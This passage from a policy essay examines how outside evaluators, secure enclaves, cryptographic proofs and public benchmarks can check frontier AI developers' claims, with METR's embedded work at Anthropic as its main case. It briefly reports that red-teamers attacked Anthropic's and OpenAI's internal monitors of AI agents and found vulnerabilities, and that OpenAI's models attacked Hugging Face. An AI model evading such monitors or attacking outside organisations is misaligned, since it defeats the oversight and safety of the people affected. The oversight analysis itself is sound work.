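| HELM | Almost all public | Public | Models can train on the questions |

The SAT is the closest parallel to the proposal. But students forget most of the questions, whereas anyone who tests a model through its developer's online service sends the developer every question, and the developer could log them. Testers therefore need to replace private questions more often for AI than for people. Hiding the questions also does not stop a developer from testing many versions of a model and publishing only the strongest result, as Meta reportedly did with 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena.

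The comparison is a set of case studies rated by judgement. It does not measure whether tests with private content and public design predict real performance better than other tests. The Face Recognition Vendor Test also gets some of its credibility from NIST, which has no commercial stake in the results, so a company that copied the design might not earn the same trust.

The proposal is also unclear about whether scoring should be private. Truong and colleagues count scoring rules as content, which should stay private, but elsewhere list scoring methods among the things to publish. They cite economic research by Ederer, Holden and Meyer showing that hiding the weights on different measures can stop people from concentrating on whichever measure is easiest to improve. But private scoring also hides mistakes, such as Anthropic's miscounted survey answer. A reasonable compromise would be to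 hide the weights while a test is in use and publish them with the old questions when the test is retired.

Most of an evaluation protocol could be public, because contamination justifies hiding only the questions still in use, their answers and perhaps, for a time, some of the scoring. It doesn't justify hiding the results, the number of attempts, the runs the tester left out or the purpose of the test.

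### Test-makers who also sell training data

Keeping a benchmark's questions private gives its curator power. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) observes that the curator alone decides who can take the test, when the questions change and how to score the answers. This is a particular problem if the curator does business with the companies it ranks.

In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2024) argue that Scale AI has a conflict of interest because it sells training data to model developers and also ranks models. Such a company has an incentive to write tests that suit its customers. Even if it doesn't do so, its training data may resemble its test questions, and the same people may write the training answers and judge the test. A model trained on their answers would then learn their preferences and score higher for matching them.

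Bansal and Maini simulated that last effect using two AI models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in place of two companies' human staff. Each model answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a smaller model on each set of answers. Both copies then responded to 805 new queries, and GPT-4o and Claude each judged the results. The copy trained on GPT-4o's answers won 51% of the comparisons when GPT-4o judged but only 39% when Claude did, and its rating on the scale Chatbot Arena uses was 44 points lower with Claude as judge. Neither copy had seen the test queries, so the gap came from the judges' preferences.

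The experiment used AI judges and a single small model, so it does not show how large the bias would be among human experts at a real company. But it did find a bias that publishing a test's design would not reveal, since two companies could publish identical designs and still favour their own customers. Bansal and Maini suggest that evaluators declare their financial ties to developers, and that different organisations handle training and testing. Declaring who pays the test-maker would not help a model answer the questions, so the risk of contamination does not justify keeping that information private.

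## The case for confidential checks by outsiders

Confidential access for vetted outsiders is appealing because most of the reasons for secrecy are reasons not to publish. If only an auditor has seen a training method or a flaw, rivals can't copy the method and attackers can't use the flaw. Company accounts are already checked in roughly this way, with the auditor seeing the invoices and shareholders seeing the auditor's opinion.

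In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that because it won't publish everything relevant to safety, it would rather give evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Its stated aim is for evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does.

Some checks also require outsiders to work inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, points out that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through an external interface before release. Much of the risk depends on how developers use and govern their models internally, which no external interface reveals. Two exercises listed in METR's *Updates* could only have been run from inside. In one, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own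 AI agents. In the other, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

Confidential access does much less to spread AI-generated findings than to show whether developers' claims are true. An evaluator who sees a drug candidate in confidence can confirm that it exists, but nobody else can make the drug. Developers still keep most of what they have discovered to themselves.

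### How embedded evaluation works

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. According to the passage that Gyges quotes, the evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess models during and after training. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

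The developer chooses the evaluator. Anthropic's published criteria include expertise in testing frontier models and independence from the company. Evaluators can't hold equity in Anthropic or depend on it financially or operationally. By mid-October it was working with METR, Accenture and SecureBio, and was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models had attacked in July.

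Evaluators are funded in different ways. METR relies on donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies, and refuses donations made by or at the direction of frontier developers' employees. It accepts a large amount of free use of the companies' models, which it needs for its tests and also uses for its own research and engineering. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic is paying Accenture and that Anthropic said in the same announcement that this is not how things should work. The fee gives Accenture a reason to want the next contract, even though a firm that large need not depend on one client.

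Six METR employees have the new access at Anthropic. They work in Anthropic's offices on its laptops, with roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams, according to a Ukrainian report (Sizov, 2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. These conversations may matter more than the laptops, because an engineer may casually mention a problem that no questionnaire covered.

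GovAI wants developers to start these assessments now, covering at least how they monitor AI agents used internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models behave as intended. It recommends that assessment be continuous, that evaluators publish detailed reports at least once a quarter, and that everyone agree in advance on how evaluators can escalate serious concerns. Without that agreement, an evaluator who finds something alarming early in a quarter could do little except tell the company and wait.

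### The struggle over publication

An evaluator with full access is of little use to the public if the company can edit the report. Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters reported on 13 October that, according to two people familiar with the private negotiations, the companies feared embedded evaluators would carry proprietary information to rivals. One of them said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

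Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both companies still wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October, weeks after their public promises. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. This account relies on unnamed sources, some of whom may have been negotiating against the companies.

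Both companies disputed parts of this description. Anthropic told Reuters that the description did not fit all of its work, since evaluators it already knows choose their own methods, reach their own findings and decide what to publish. But it keeps the right to review and approve reports by firms new to the work while they learn how its models operate. OpenAI denied seeking sign-off on entire reports. By its account, it normally takes out confidential details, and an evaluator is free to tell readers if a lot is missing. Stan also describes a contract, seen by Reuters, which states that the developers already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. That would give evaluators much more freedom than either company described in its reply.

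Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic gave up the veto in the terms it announced for METR's embedded team. As Sizov quotes the terms, the company can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' design. METR can publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

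METR had set out its own conditions the day before. In its statement of approach, it asks for the right to disclose whether a company made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on redacted material. The second disclosure is more useful, because a reader who knows only that a report has redactions can't tell whether they hide a customer's name or the main reason for the conclusion.

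The terms still vary widely, even for the same evaluator and company within a single month. Jurkovic and colleagues published their October review under an agreement that predated Anthropic's announcement, and said they expected different terms in future. METR published its assessment of research speed in November, after the announcement, but the terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information.

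| Arrangement | What the company may do | What the evaluator may say |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of 20 October | Veto the review or cut any part | METR stated that Anthropic cut nothing |
| METR's assessment of 5 November | Cut any non-public information | Whether there were cuts, and whether findings depended on them |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Cut preset categories only, with no veto | What kind of cuts there were, and whether they were justified |
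| OpenAI, by its own account | Remove secret details | That the cuts were large |

The right to describe redactions is a clever compromise, since it makes excessive secrecy embarrassing without exposing the secret. But METR found that some of the November redactions were hard to describe clearly without giving away the sensitive information, and the better a redaction hides something important, the more often this will happen. Company employees also decide what counts as "information about the design of its models", so it is unclear how narrow that category will be.

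### Can the company's guest be a check on the company?

Gyges argues that METR can't act as a check on Anthropic because it isn't independent enough, it has too few people, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also says that offering METR as a check looks like an attempt to evade oversight. The essay doesn't accuse METR of dishonesty, and it praises METR's candour. Much of the argument would apply to any evaluator working on similar terms.

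Gyges compares the independence of METR's staff with that required of accountants. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest under the law. METR shares Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, with some employees of AI companies, and Gyges suspects that under accountants' rules METR would have to withdraw from work on Anthropic. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Disclosure helps readers, but it doesn't make it easier for an evaluator to write that a friend's team did careless work.

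Few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, and most of those people know each other. This is the usual defence of using evaluators who have friends at the company, but it is also a reason to bring in several kinds of evaluator. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If a second team with no friends at the company can repeat the first team's tests, the friendships matter less. Solaiman has an interest in the question, because Hugging Face may become one of Anthropic's evaluators.

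METR's published record gives some support to each side. METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic more than once. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A captured evaluator would probably not have written that. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several developers, says that the need for good working relationships shaped the project. METR gave companies the option to leave without the public hearing about it. It also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and some interesting supporting details were removed without any notice in the report. These concessions are small, but they are the kind Gyges would predict,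 and the public knows about them only because METR chose to disclose them.

The objection about staff is partly out of date. METR said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and it now lists 27 technical staff, besides its leadership and policy teams. That is still small for an organisation that reviews several of the world's richest companies while running its own research programme. Money won't fix this quickly, because the people best qualified to join METR often work at the companies it evaluates, and hiring them brings in social ties to those companies along with expertise.

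Delay is another problem. METR published its doubts about the July models on 5 November, almost four months after the date in question, and Anthropic had released newer models by then. A check that arrives after a decision can only influence the next one. Nothing suggests that a lack of staff was the main cause of the delay, since negotiating over redactions also takes time. Continuous access should shorten the delay, which is one of the better reasons to embed evaluators rather than invite them in for each report.

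The hardest objection to answer is that the company can revoke an evaluator's access. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, who work alongside a bank's employees. But bank supervisors get their authority from the law, so a bank cannot dismiss them, and they can order it to change what it does. METR's authority comes from an agreement with Anthropic. It can't order the company to do anything, and Anthropic could decline to renew the agreement if METR became too troublesome. An older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, says that METR had not meant to claim that it audited anyone or provided meaningful oversight. Gyges's criticism therefore applies more strongly to the comparison with banking than to METR.

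Supporters can reply that throwing out a respected evaluator would publicly embarrass the developer, and that this risk protects the evaluator. The protection depends on people finding out, so a silent exit undermines it. It is also stronger at a company that has promoted its openness than at one that has never given anyone access, which loses nothing by continuing to refuse.

A law could govern both how evaluators are chosen and whether companies can remove them. The open letter backed by AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton calls for an international AI regulator, which could assign evaluators to companies, pay them from a common levy and forbid their removal. The letter also demands public disclosure of AI breaches, which would end negotiation over whether to redact them. Illinois's audit law won't go that far, because developers will commission their own auditors. Even with a well-designed law,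 auditors may not yet have enough definite claims to verify, as Cotra suspects, so for the next few years embedded evaluators may do more good as investigators than as certifiers.

### Testing a model that nobody can see

Some checks might not require trusting any person with secrets. Suppose a government institute has written questions that test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. The institute doesn't want to give the developer the questions, because they are dangerous and the model might later be trained on them. The developer doesn't want to hand over the model. Today one side usually gives way. For example, the institute may send its questions through the developer's online service.

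A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer in which the hardware keeps data encrypted, so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read it. It lets two parties combine their secrets without showing them to each other:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that will run the test. Both read its code to make sure that it can release nothing except the results they have agreed on.
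2. The computer loads the program into the enclave.
3. The chip issues a signed fingerprint of the program it has loaded, a step called attestation. Each side compares the fingerprint with the code it approved.
4. The developer encrypts the model and the evaluator encrypts the questions. Each sends its file, with a key that only the approved program can use.
5. The program unlocks both files inside the enclave, puts the questions to the model and scores the answers.
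6. The agreed results come out. The model, the questions and the individual answers stay inside, and the program deletes them.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tried this approach with Anthropic as the developer and the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, as the evaluator. They used public test data and GPT-2, which OpenAI had released to the public in 2019, so neither side risked revealing a secret. The trial is good evidence that the software can carry out the steps and that the organisations can agree on a procedure. It is weak evidence that a developer would put its most valuable model through the same process, or that the process would work for a model hundreds of times larger, spread across many chips that all need protection.

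Enclaves also shift the need for trust without removing it. Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer, whose signature makes attestation work. Researchers have broken several generations of enclaves, often by physically tampering with the machine, so security also depends on who controls access to the computer. An evaluator still needs to know that the model in the enclave is the one the company uses. Matching fingerprints can prove that the two files are identical, but only if somebody has taken a fingerprint of the model in use.

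For a fixed test with a numerical score, these problems look solvable, and an enclave would be much better than sending private questions to the developer. An enclave is much less useful for open-ended investigation, because an evaluator who sees only the agreed results can't notice a strange answer from the model or ask an engineer about it.

### Proof without disclosure

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. The standard illustration has a red ball, a green ball and a colour-blind friend who thinks they look the same. The friend hides the balls behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. Someone who can see the colours will always answer correctly. Someone who is bluffing has to guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is

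(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

or about one in a million. After 20 rounds the friend has good reason to believe that the balls differ, but still has no idea which one is red.

For an AI model, the developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that reveals nothing about the model but can't be matched to a different one later. The developer then runs the model on a test and produces a cryptographic proof that the committed model's answers earned the reported score. Anyone can check the proof to confirm that the developer did not make up the score or use another model, without learning anything about the model's inner workings. Unlike an enclave, this method does not rely on a chip manufacturer, and unlike an embedded evaluator, it lets everyone verify the result themselves.

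The main practical limit is computing power. Producing a proof takes vastly more computing than the calculation it covers, because the developer has to prove every step of the arithmetic, and a large model performs billions of steps for each word it writes. Proving that a company trained a model in a particular way would take far more still, because training repeats such calculations many times over.

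Proofs would still have the other limits even if they took no effort to produce. The developer runs the test and so sees the questions, which brings back the risk of contamination. It could also run 50 tests and prove only the most flattering result, unless it had to commit to the list of tests beforehand. The most important limit is that a proof shows that a calculation was done correctly, not that the result means what the developer claims. Anthropic could have published its miscounted staff survey with a valid proof that the numbers were added up correctly. METR caught the mistake by looking at the answers.

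Events in 2026 exposed a more awkward limit of zero-knowledge proofs, which are reliable only if the mathematics behind them prevents forgery. Nobody has shown that the cryptographic weaknesses Anthropic and OpenAI found extend to these proofs. But the companies that would be checked this way now know things about cryptography that the people checking the proofs do not. Until the details are public, a cautious regulator would not rely on this method alone.

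### From one group to two

If an evaluator sees everything and publishes little, knowledge spreads from one small group to two. The second group may be honest and useful, but for everyone else the situation has changed less than it seems. Six METR employees, whom voters did not choose and cannot remove, can now examine material of a kind that Anthropic has kept from a British parliamentary committee that asked about it.

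An evaluator with enough access to several developers could also learn what none of them knows, namely which company is ahead, by how much and why. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it also advises governments. It has a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office, works with the UK AI Security Institute and belongs to a consortium run by the US standards agency. Its private knowledge presumably improves its advice, but officials can't examine the grounds for that advice, so they depend on METR instead of on the companies.

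The ban on working at two developers at once, which the companies discussed, would limit this by keeping any one person from making the comparison. It would also make evaluators worse at their job, because someone who has seen how two companies handle the same risk can more easily spot a poor safeguard. Sending company employees to watch the evaluators would also make the checks less effective, because an engineer with doubts about a safety decision is unlikely to voice them in front of a colleague sent to watch.

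Sharing secrets with an outside evaluator also gives thieves a second target. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems. In March attackers stole a key to publicly available models and ran up a large bill, and in May others probed its infrastructure and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which limit how much a single careless or disloyal employee could reveal. A nonprofit will still find it hard to match the defences of the companies whose secrets it holds. Embedding has an advantage here, because evaluators who work on the developer's own machines need to take less information away with them.

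Confidential access reduces a developer's knowledge advantage most when the secrecy is temporary. GovAI's quarterly reports would help, as would several evaluators who can disagree in public. Redactions could also expire, as Google DeepMind's reported embargo on strategic papers does. If a redacted passage became public after a year unless the company could show it was still dangerous, outside scientists could eventually check whether the evaluators had been right.

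## Whether outsiders can check a developer's claims

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Nobody could test this claim by using Claude, because it concerned the company's rate of progress and much of the evidence came from unreleased models. A METR team examined that evidence inside the company from August to October. The team's work is a good test of how much a well-placed outsider can establish, and how much of the result everyone else has to take on trust.

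### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the speedup came from AI. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also shared its own analyses of the speedup and its forecasts for a future model.

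Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests from the assessment team, and that the team neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Because the team worked from records and interviews, it could catch a poor inference from the data but would have had much more trouble catching wrong data. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split computing power between capabilities and safety, so the assessment does not verify that split. The team also disclosed that one member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

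The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The research group Epoch AI designed the original. METR put Anthropic's models on a timeline, and for models the company never released it used the day they became available to most employees. It then compared growth in the scores before and after October 2025:

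acceleration = points gained per month since October 2025 ÷ points gained per month before

The estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, one year brings nearly as much progress as two years did before.

The true uncertainty is wider than the interval, which covers only the noise in each model's score and not the choice of which models to include. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when the team changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. It was 1.4 when the analysis included every developer's models. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic understated its earlier scores or because other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which could make the later rise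 look steeper than it was.

Most of the team still settled on a rate about twice the old one, partly because of evidence it could not publish. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or language model can grade. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the team cautioned that "messy" tasks might not show the same acceleration.

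### How much of the speedup comes from AI

The speedup is harder to explain than to measure. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computing power as an explanation. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

Little of the evidence for that 80% figure is public. One Anthropic researcher told the team that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speedup came from AI.

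In informal emoji polls on the company's messaging system, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR rightly treated this as very loose evidence, because people can badly misjudge their own speed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which AI tools were randomly allowed or barred on real programming tasks. The programmers took 19% longer with the tools, but believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools in that trial are long out of date, so the slowdown isn't evidence of how useful AI is now.

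Even if the staff were right, faster work would not speed up progress by the same amount. An experiment that takes an hour to program instead of two days may still wait a week for computers, and it may fail.

### What readers can and can't see

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it saw but could not describe includes key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These gaps affect some of its conclusions more than others.

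| Conclusion | What readers can see | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Models are improving about twice as fast | The benchmark index, with several ways of analysing it | Intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
| AI causes most of the speedup | Staff polls, remarks from interviews and METR's rough percentage | METR's main reasons |
| No bottleneck is holding progress back | The conclusion | The details of possible bottlenecks |

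A sceptical reader can dispute the first conclusion by choosing different assumptions and getting 1.1 instead of 1.9. Readers have much less information for disputing the conclusions about AI's share and bottlenecks, which is unfortunate because those two bear most directly on whether progress will keep accelerating.

Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to put it together, so publishing everything would not have settled the matter. But extra readers help most when evidence is ambiguous. The public currently has to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words. METR also acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access, which may help explain why it complained so mildly.

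Outsiders can rerun benchmarks on released models, but the first conclusion depends on the scores of unreleased models, which they cannot reproduce. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and that the pace did not otherwise change. The unreleased models' scores make that argument hard to sustain.

People who took Anthropic at its word predicted the acceleration in progress better than well-informed outsiders who reasoned from public evidence. By Mowshowitz's account, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Mowshowitz was unsurprised, because the companies had been saying for months that progress was speeding up. Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in the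 document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier. This reflects well on Anthropic's candour about the direction of change, but trusting a company is not the same as checking its claims, and it would fail with a less candid company.

### The two August reports

METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the speedup below a factor of 2. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". When METR worked through the private figures, one leading indicator pointed to a speedup of 1.97 times.

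The public statement of "less than two" was consistent with the central estimate of 1.97, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and that the company thought the true figure might be higher. Brinsa reports METR's suggestion that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Chan and Huamani quote METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

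A factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's own safety policy uses it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on its updated threshold for the automation of AI research. Under the policy in force since July, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes it, the company has reached "dramatic acceleration" when it meets two conditions:

- It observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as at their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
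- The change is plausibly due to AI doing research, and not to growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic said in its stock market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has. METR judged it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed the early warning threshold that applied at the time.

Readers can't tell from the published figures whether progress has reached the threshold in Anthropic's policy. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy compares it with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If March 2024 to October 2025 was a slow period for Anthropic, progress could be twice as fast as in METR's baseline and still fall short of the threshold. Anthropic could remove much of the doubt by publishing the baseline rate it uses and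 the calculation behind it.

Outsiders were better able to check Anthropic's claims six months earlier, when METR could fall back on its own tests of a released model to judge the February report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that this report also relied substantially on private material, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration. But its central claim was that a model could not do certain things, so anyone with access to the model could look for a counterexample.

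In February, METR objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked a substantial speedup short of full automation. By August, the main question was whether there was such a speedup. No one can answer this by testing a released model, because the answer depends on how Anthropic's staff and models work together.

### What one published number implies

Outsiders can still check whether a company's published figures are consistent with each other. Cotra, who did not see the unredacted assessment, asked how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work for AI to double the pace of progress.

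A model's capabilities depend on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the training methods use that power. Suppose each contributed one unit of progress a year. If computing power still contributes one unit, methods must contribute three to double the total from two to four, so they have to improve three times as fast. The multiple would be smaller if methods had contributed more than half of the earlier progress. Cotra estimates the multiple at 2.5 to 3, and uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the speedup and AI's share of it.

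Better methods depend in turn on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

research output = labour^½ × experimental computing power^½

If the computing power for experiments stays on its old path, doubling research output takes 2² = 4 times as much labour, and tripling it takes 3² = 9 times as much. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so Cotra raises the estimate to about 10, close to the 12 from the staff polls.

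The match is less impressive than it looks. If labour counted for two-thirds of research output instead of half, the required increase before the last adjustment would be about 3 to 5 times, not 4 to 9. Outsiders don't have the data to tell which weight is right, and the figure of 12 came from emoji. Cotra's calculation shows that a doubling and the staff's reports could both be true, but not that either is.

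### The best of 27 versions

A published benchmark score can be accurate and still mislead if the company chose it from many, even though a score on a named test looks easier to check than a rate of progress.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that a few companies could test many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the one they liked. The most they found was 27, which Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. The researchers detected private versions by asking the site's anonymous models who had made them, which they could do only because the testing took place in public. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

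To see the effect of choosing, suppose that all 27 versions are equally good. Each one's score is its true level plus some random noise, because different users happen to vote on different questions. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected score of the best version is

true level + 2.0σ

So if σ is 10 points, a company that publishes the best of 27 gains about 20 points without improving its model. A rival with an equally good model and one submission expects to gain nothing. The chance that a single version scores at least 2σ above its true level is about 2.3%, but the chance that at least one of 27 does is

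1 − (0.977)²⁷ ≈ 47%

Most of the gain comes from the first few attempts. The best of 10 attempts is expected to score about 1.5σ too high, and the best of 100 about 2.5σ.

In practice the versions are not equally good, so some of the winner's lead is real. Testing the winner again with new votes would show how much, because luck in the first test does not carry over to the second. A version might also win because its makers tuned it to please voters, which a second round of voting would not reveal. The version of Llama 4 that did so well on Chatbot Arena was experimental and tuned for conversation. The version Meta released ranked far lower when the site tested it. Outsiders could find this out because anyone could download the released model.

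In theory, readers could protect themselves by assuming the worst about any result a company leaves out, but only if they know the result exists. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that sellers will then reveal what they know, provided that buyers know the information exists and can verify it once they see it. The silent seller with the best information gains by disclosing it, then the next best does, until only the worst has any reason to stay silent. A reader who doesn't know that a developer tested 26 other versions has no reason to discount the published score, so the number of attempts is among the most useful facts a developer could disclose.

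Whoever runs the test may have little reason to insist on that disclosure. *Strategic Evaluation* (Laufer, Kleinberg, Levy and colleagues, 2023) models an evaluation as an interaction between the subject, the evaluator and society. The evaluator, like the subject, acts in its own interest and may design a test that benefits itself to society's detriment. Much of the earlier work on gaming tests had treated only the subject as self-interested. The operator of a leaderboard, for instance, needs famous models to attract visitors, and so has a reason to offer their makers generous terms. The model does not show how common this is, but it explains why a test isn't trustworthy merely because someone other than the developer runs it.

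### Tests the developer has already seen

Readers need to know whether a model was trained on the test questions. For 21 of the 30 models in the train-test overlap study, developers had not published enough information for outsiders to tell.

Keeping test questions private is supposed to prevent developers from training on them, but it can't stop a developer that owns the questions. In late 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems on which the best models then scored about 2%. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. Epoch disclosed only around then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

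Epoch AI (2025) said in *Clarifying the creation and use of the FrontierMath benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to them and their solutions, apart from a set that Epoch held back. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch accepted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

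Nothing shows that OpenAI broke the agreement. But when Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored only about 10%. Epoch offered several innocent explanations: OpenAI might have used more computing power in its own test, Epoch had used a newer set of problems, and the released model was not the one from December. All are plausible, but outsiders could not test which was right because OpenAI never released the December model.

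Holding some test problems back from the developer, as Epoch did, is a better safeguard than the developer's promise not to train on the test. If a model does much better on problems the developer has seen than on equally hard problems the developer hasn't seen, contamination is a likely cause. This comparison needs enough held-back problems, since a gap of a few percentage points on 50 problems could easily be luck.

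Developers publish too little for outsiders to check their claims routinely. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) scored companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used for training, and how people use their models and with what effects. Part of the fall may not reflect a change in behaviour, because the researchers changed some of the criteria and added companies. The index doesn't test whether disclosures are true, so a high score means only that outsiders have more information to check.

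### A finding that anyone can check

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was found with Claude and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so outsiders can check it.

A proof in Lean starts from a precise statement of the theorem. Each later step must follow by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier results, and a small program called the kernel rejects the proof if any step doesn't. Alpöge's proof ran to 17 million lines, far more than anyone could read. To check it, people only had to confirm that the few lines stating the theorem expressed the Riemann hypothesis, that the proof added no axioms of its own, and that the kernel accepted it.

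The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct a day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed it with separate computer checks and also confirmed a version of only 76,000 lines (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

The checkers did not have to trust Anthropic, because the usual worries about a test score do not affect whether a proof is valid. This proof would hold even if Claude had failed 27 times before it succeeded, if it had trained on every mathematics paper ever written, or if Anthropic kept its training methods secret and had a great deal to gain from the announcement.

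Outsiders can check the proof, but it establishes only the mathematical result. It can't show how much Alpöge contributed, how many other problems Claude failed to solve or what the attempt cost. Anyone who wants to know whether AI can now do such work without expert guidance has to rely on Alpöge's and Anthropic's account.

Outsiders can't check a proof that a company keeps private. For some secret findings, though, a demonstration can stand in for publication. If a company says it can forge a certain kind of digital signature, an outsider could create a key pair, give the company only the public key, and choose a message for it to sign. A valid signature would be strong evidence of the ability without revealing the method. Many other findings can't be demonstrated this quickly. A drug candidate's formula doesn't show whether the drug works, and finding out takes years of trials.

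### Which claims outsiders can settle

Outsiders can check some published results, such as formal proofs, without knowing the developer's methods. Secrecy about methods is a modest obstacle to checking what a released model can do, since anyone can test the model. But when a model fails a test, it may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough, and tests are becoming less informative as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that even public models' research abilities are getting harder to measure. METR noted the same problem inside Anthropic, where models increasingly score near the top of the benchmarks.

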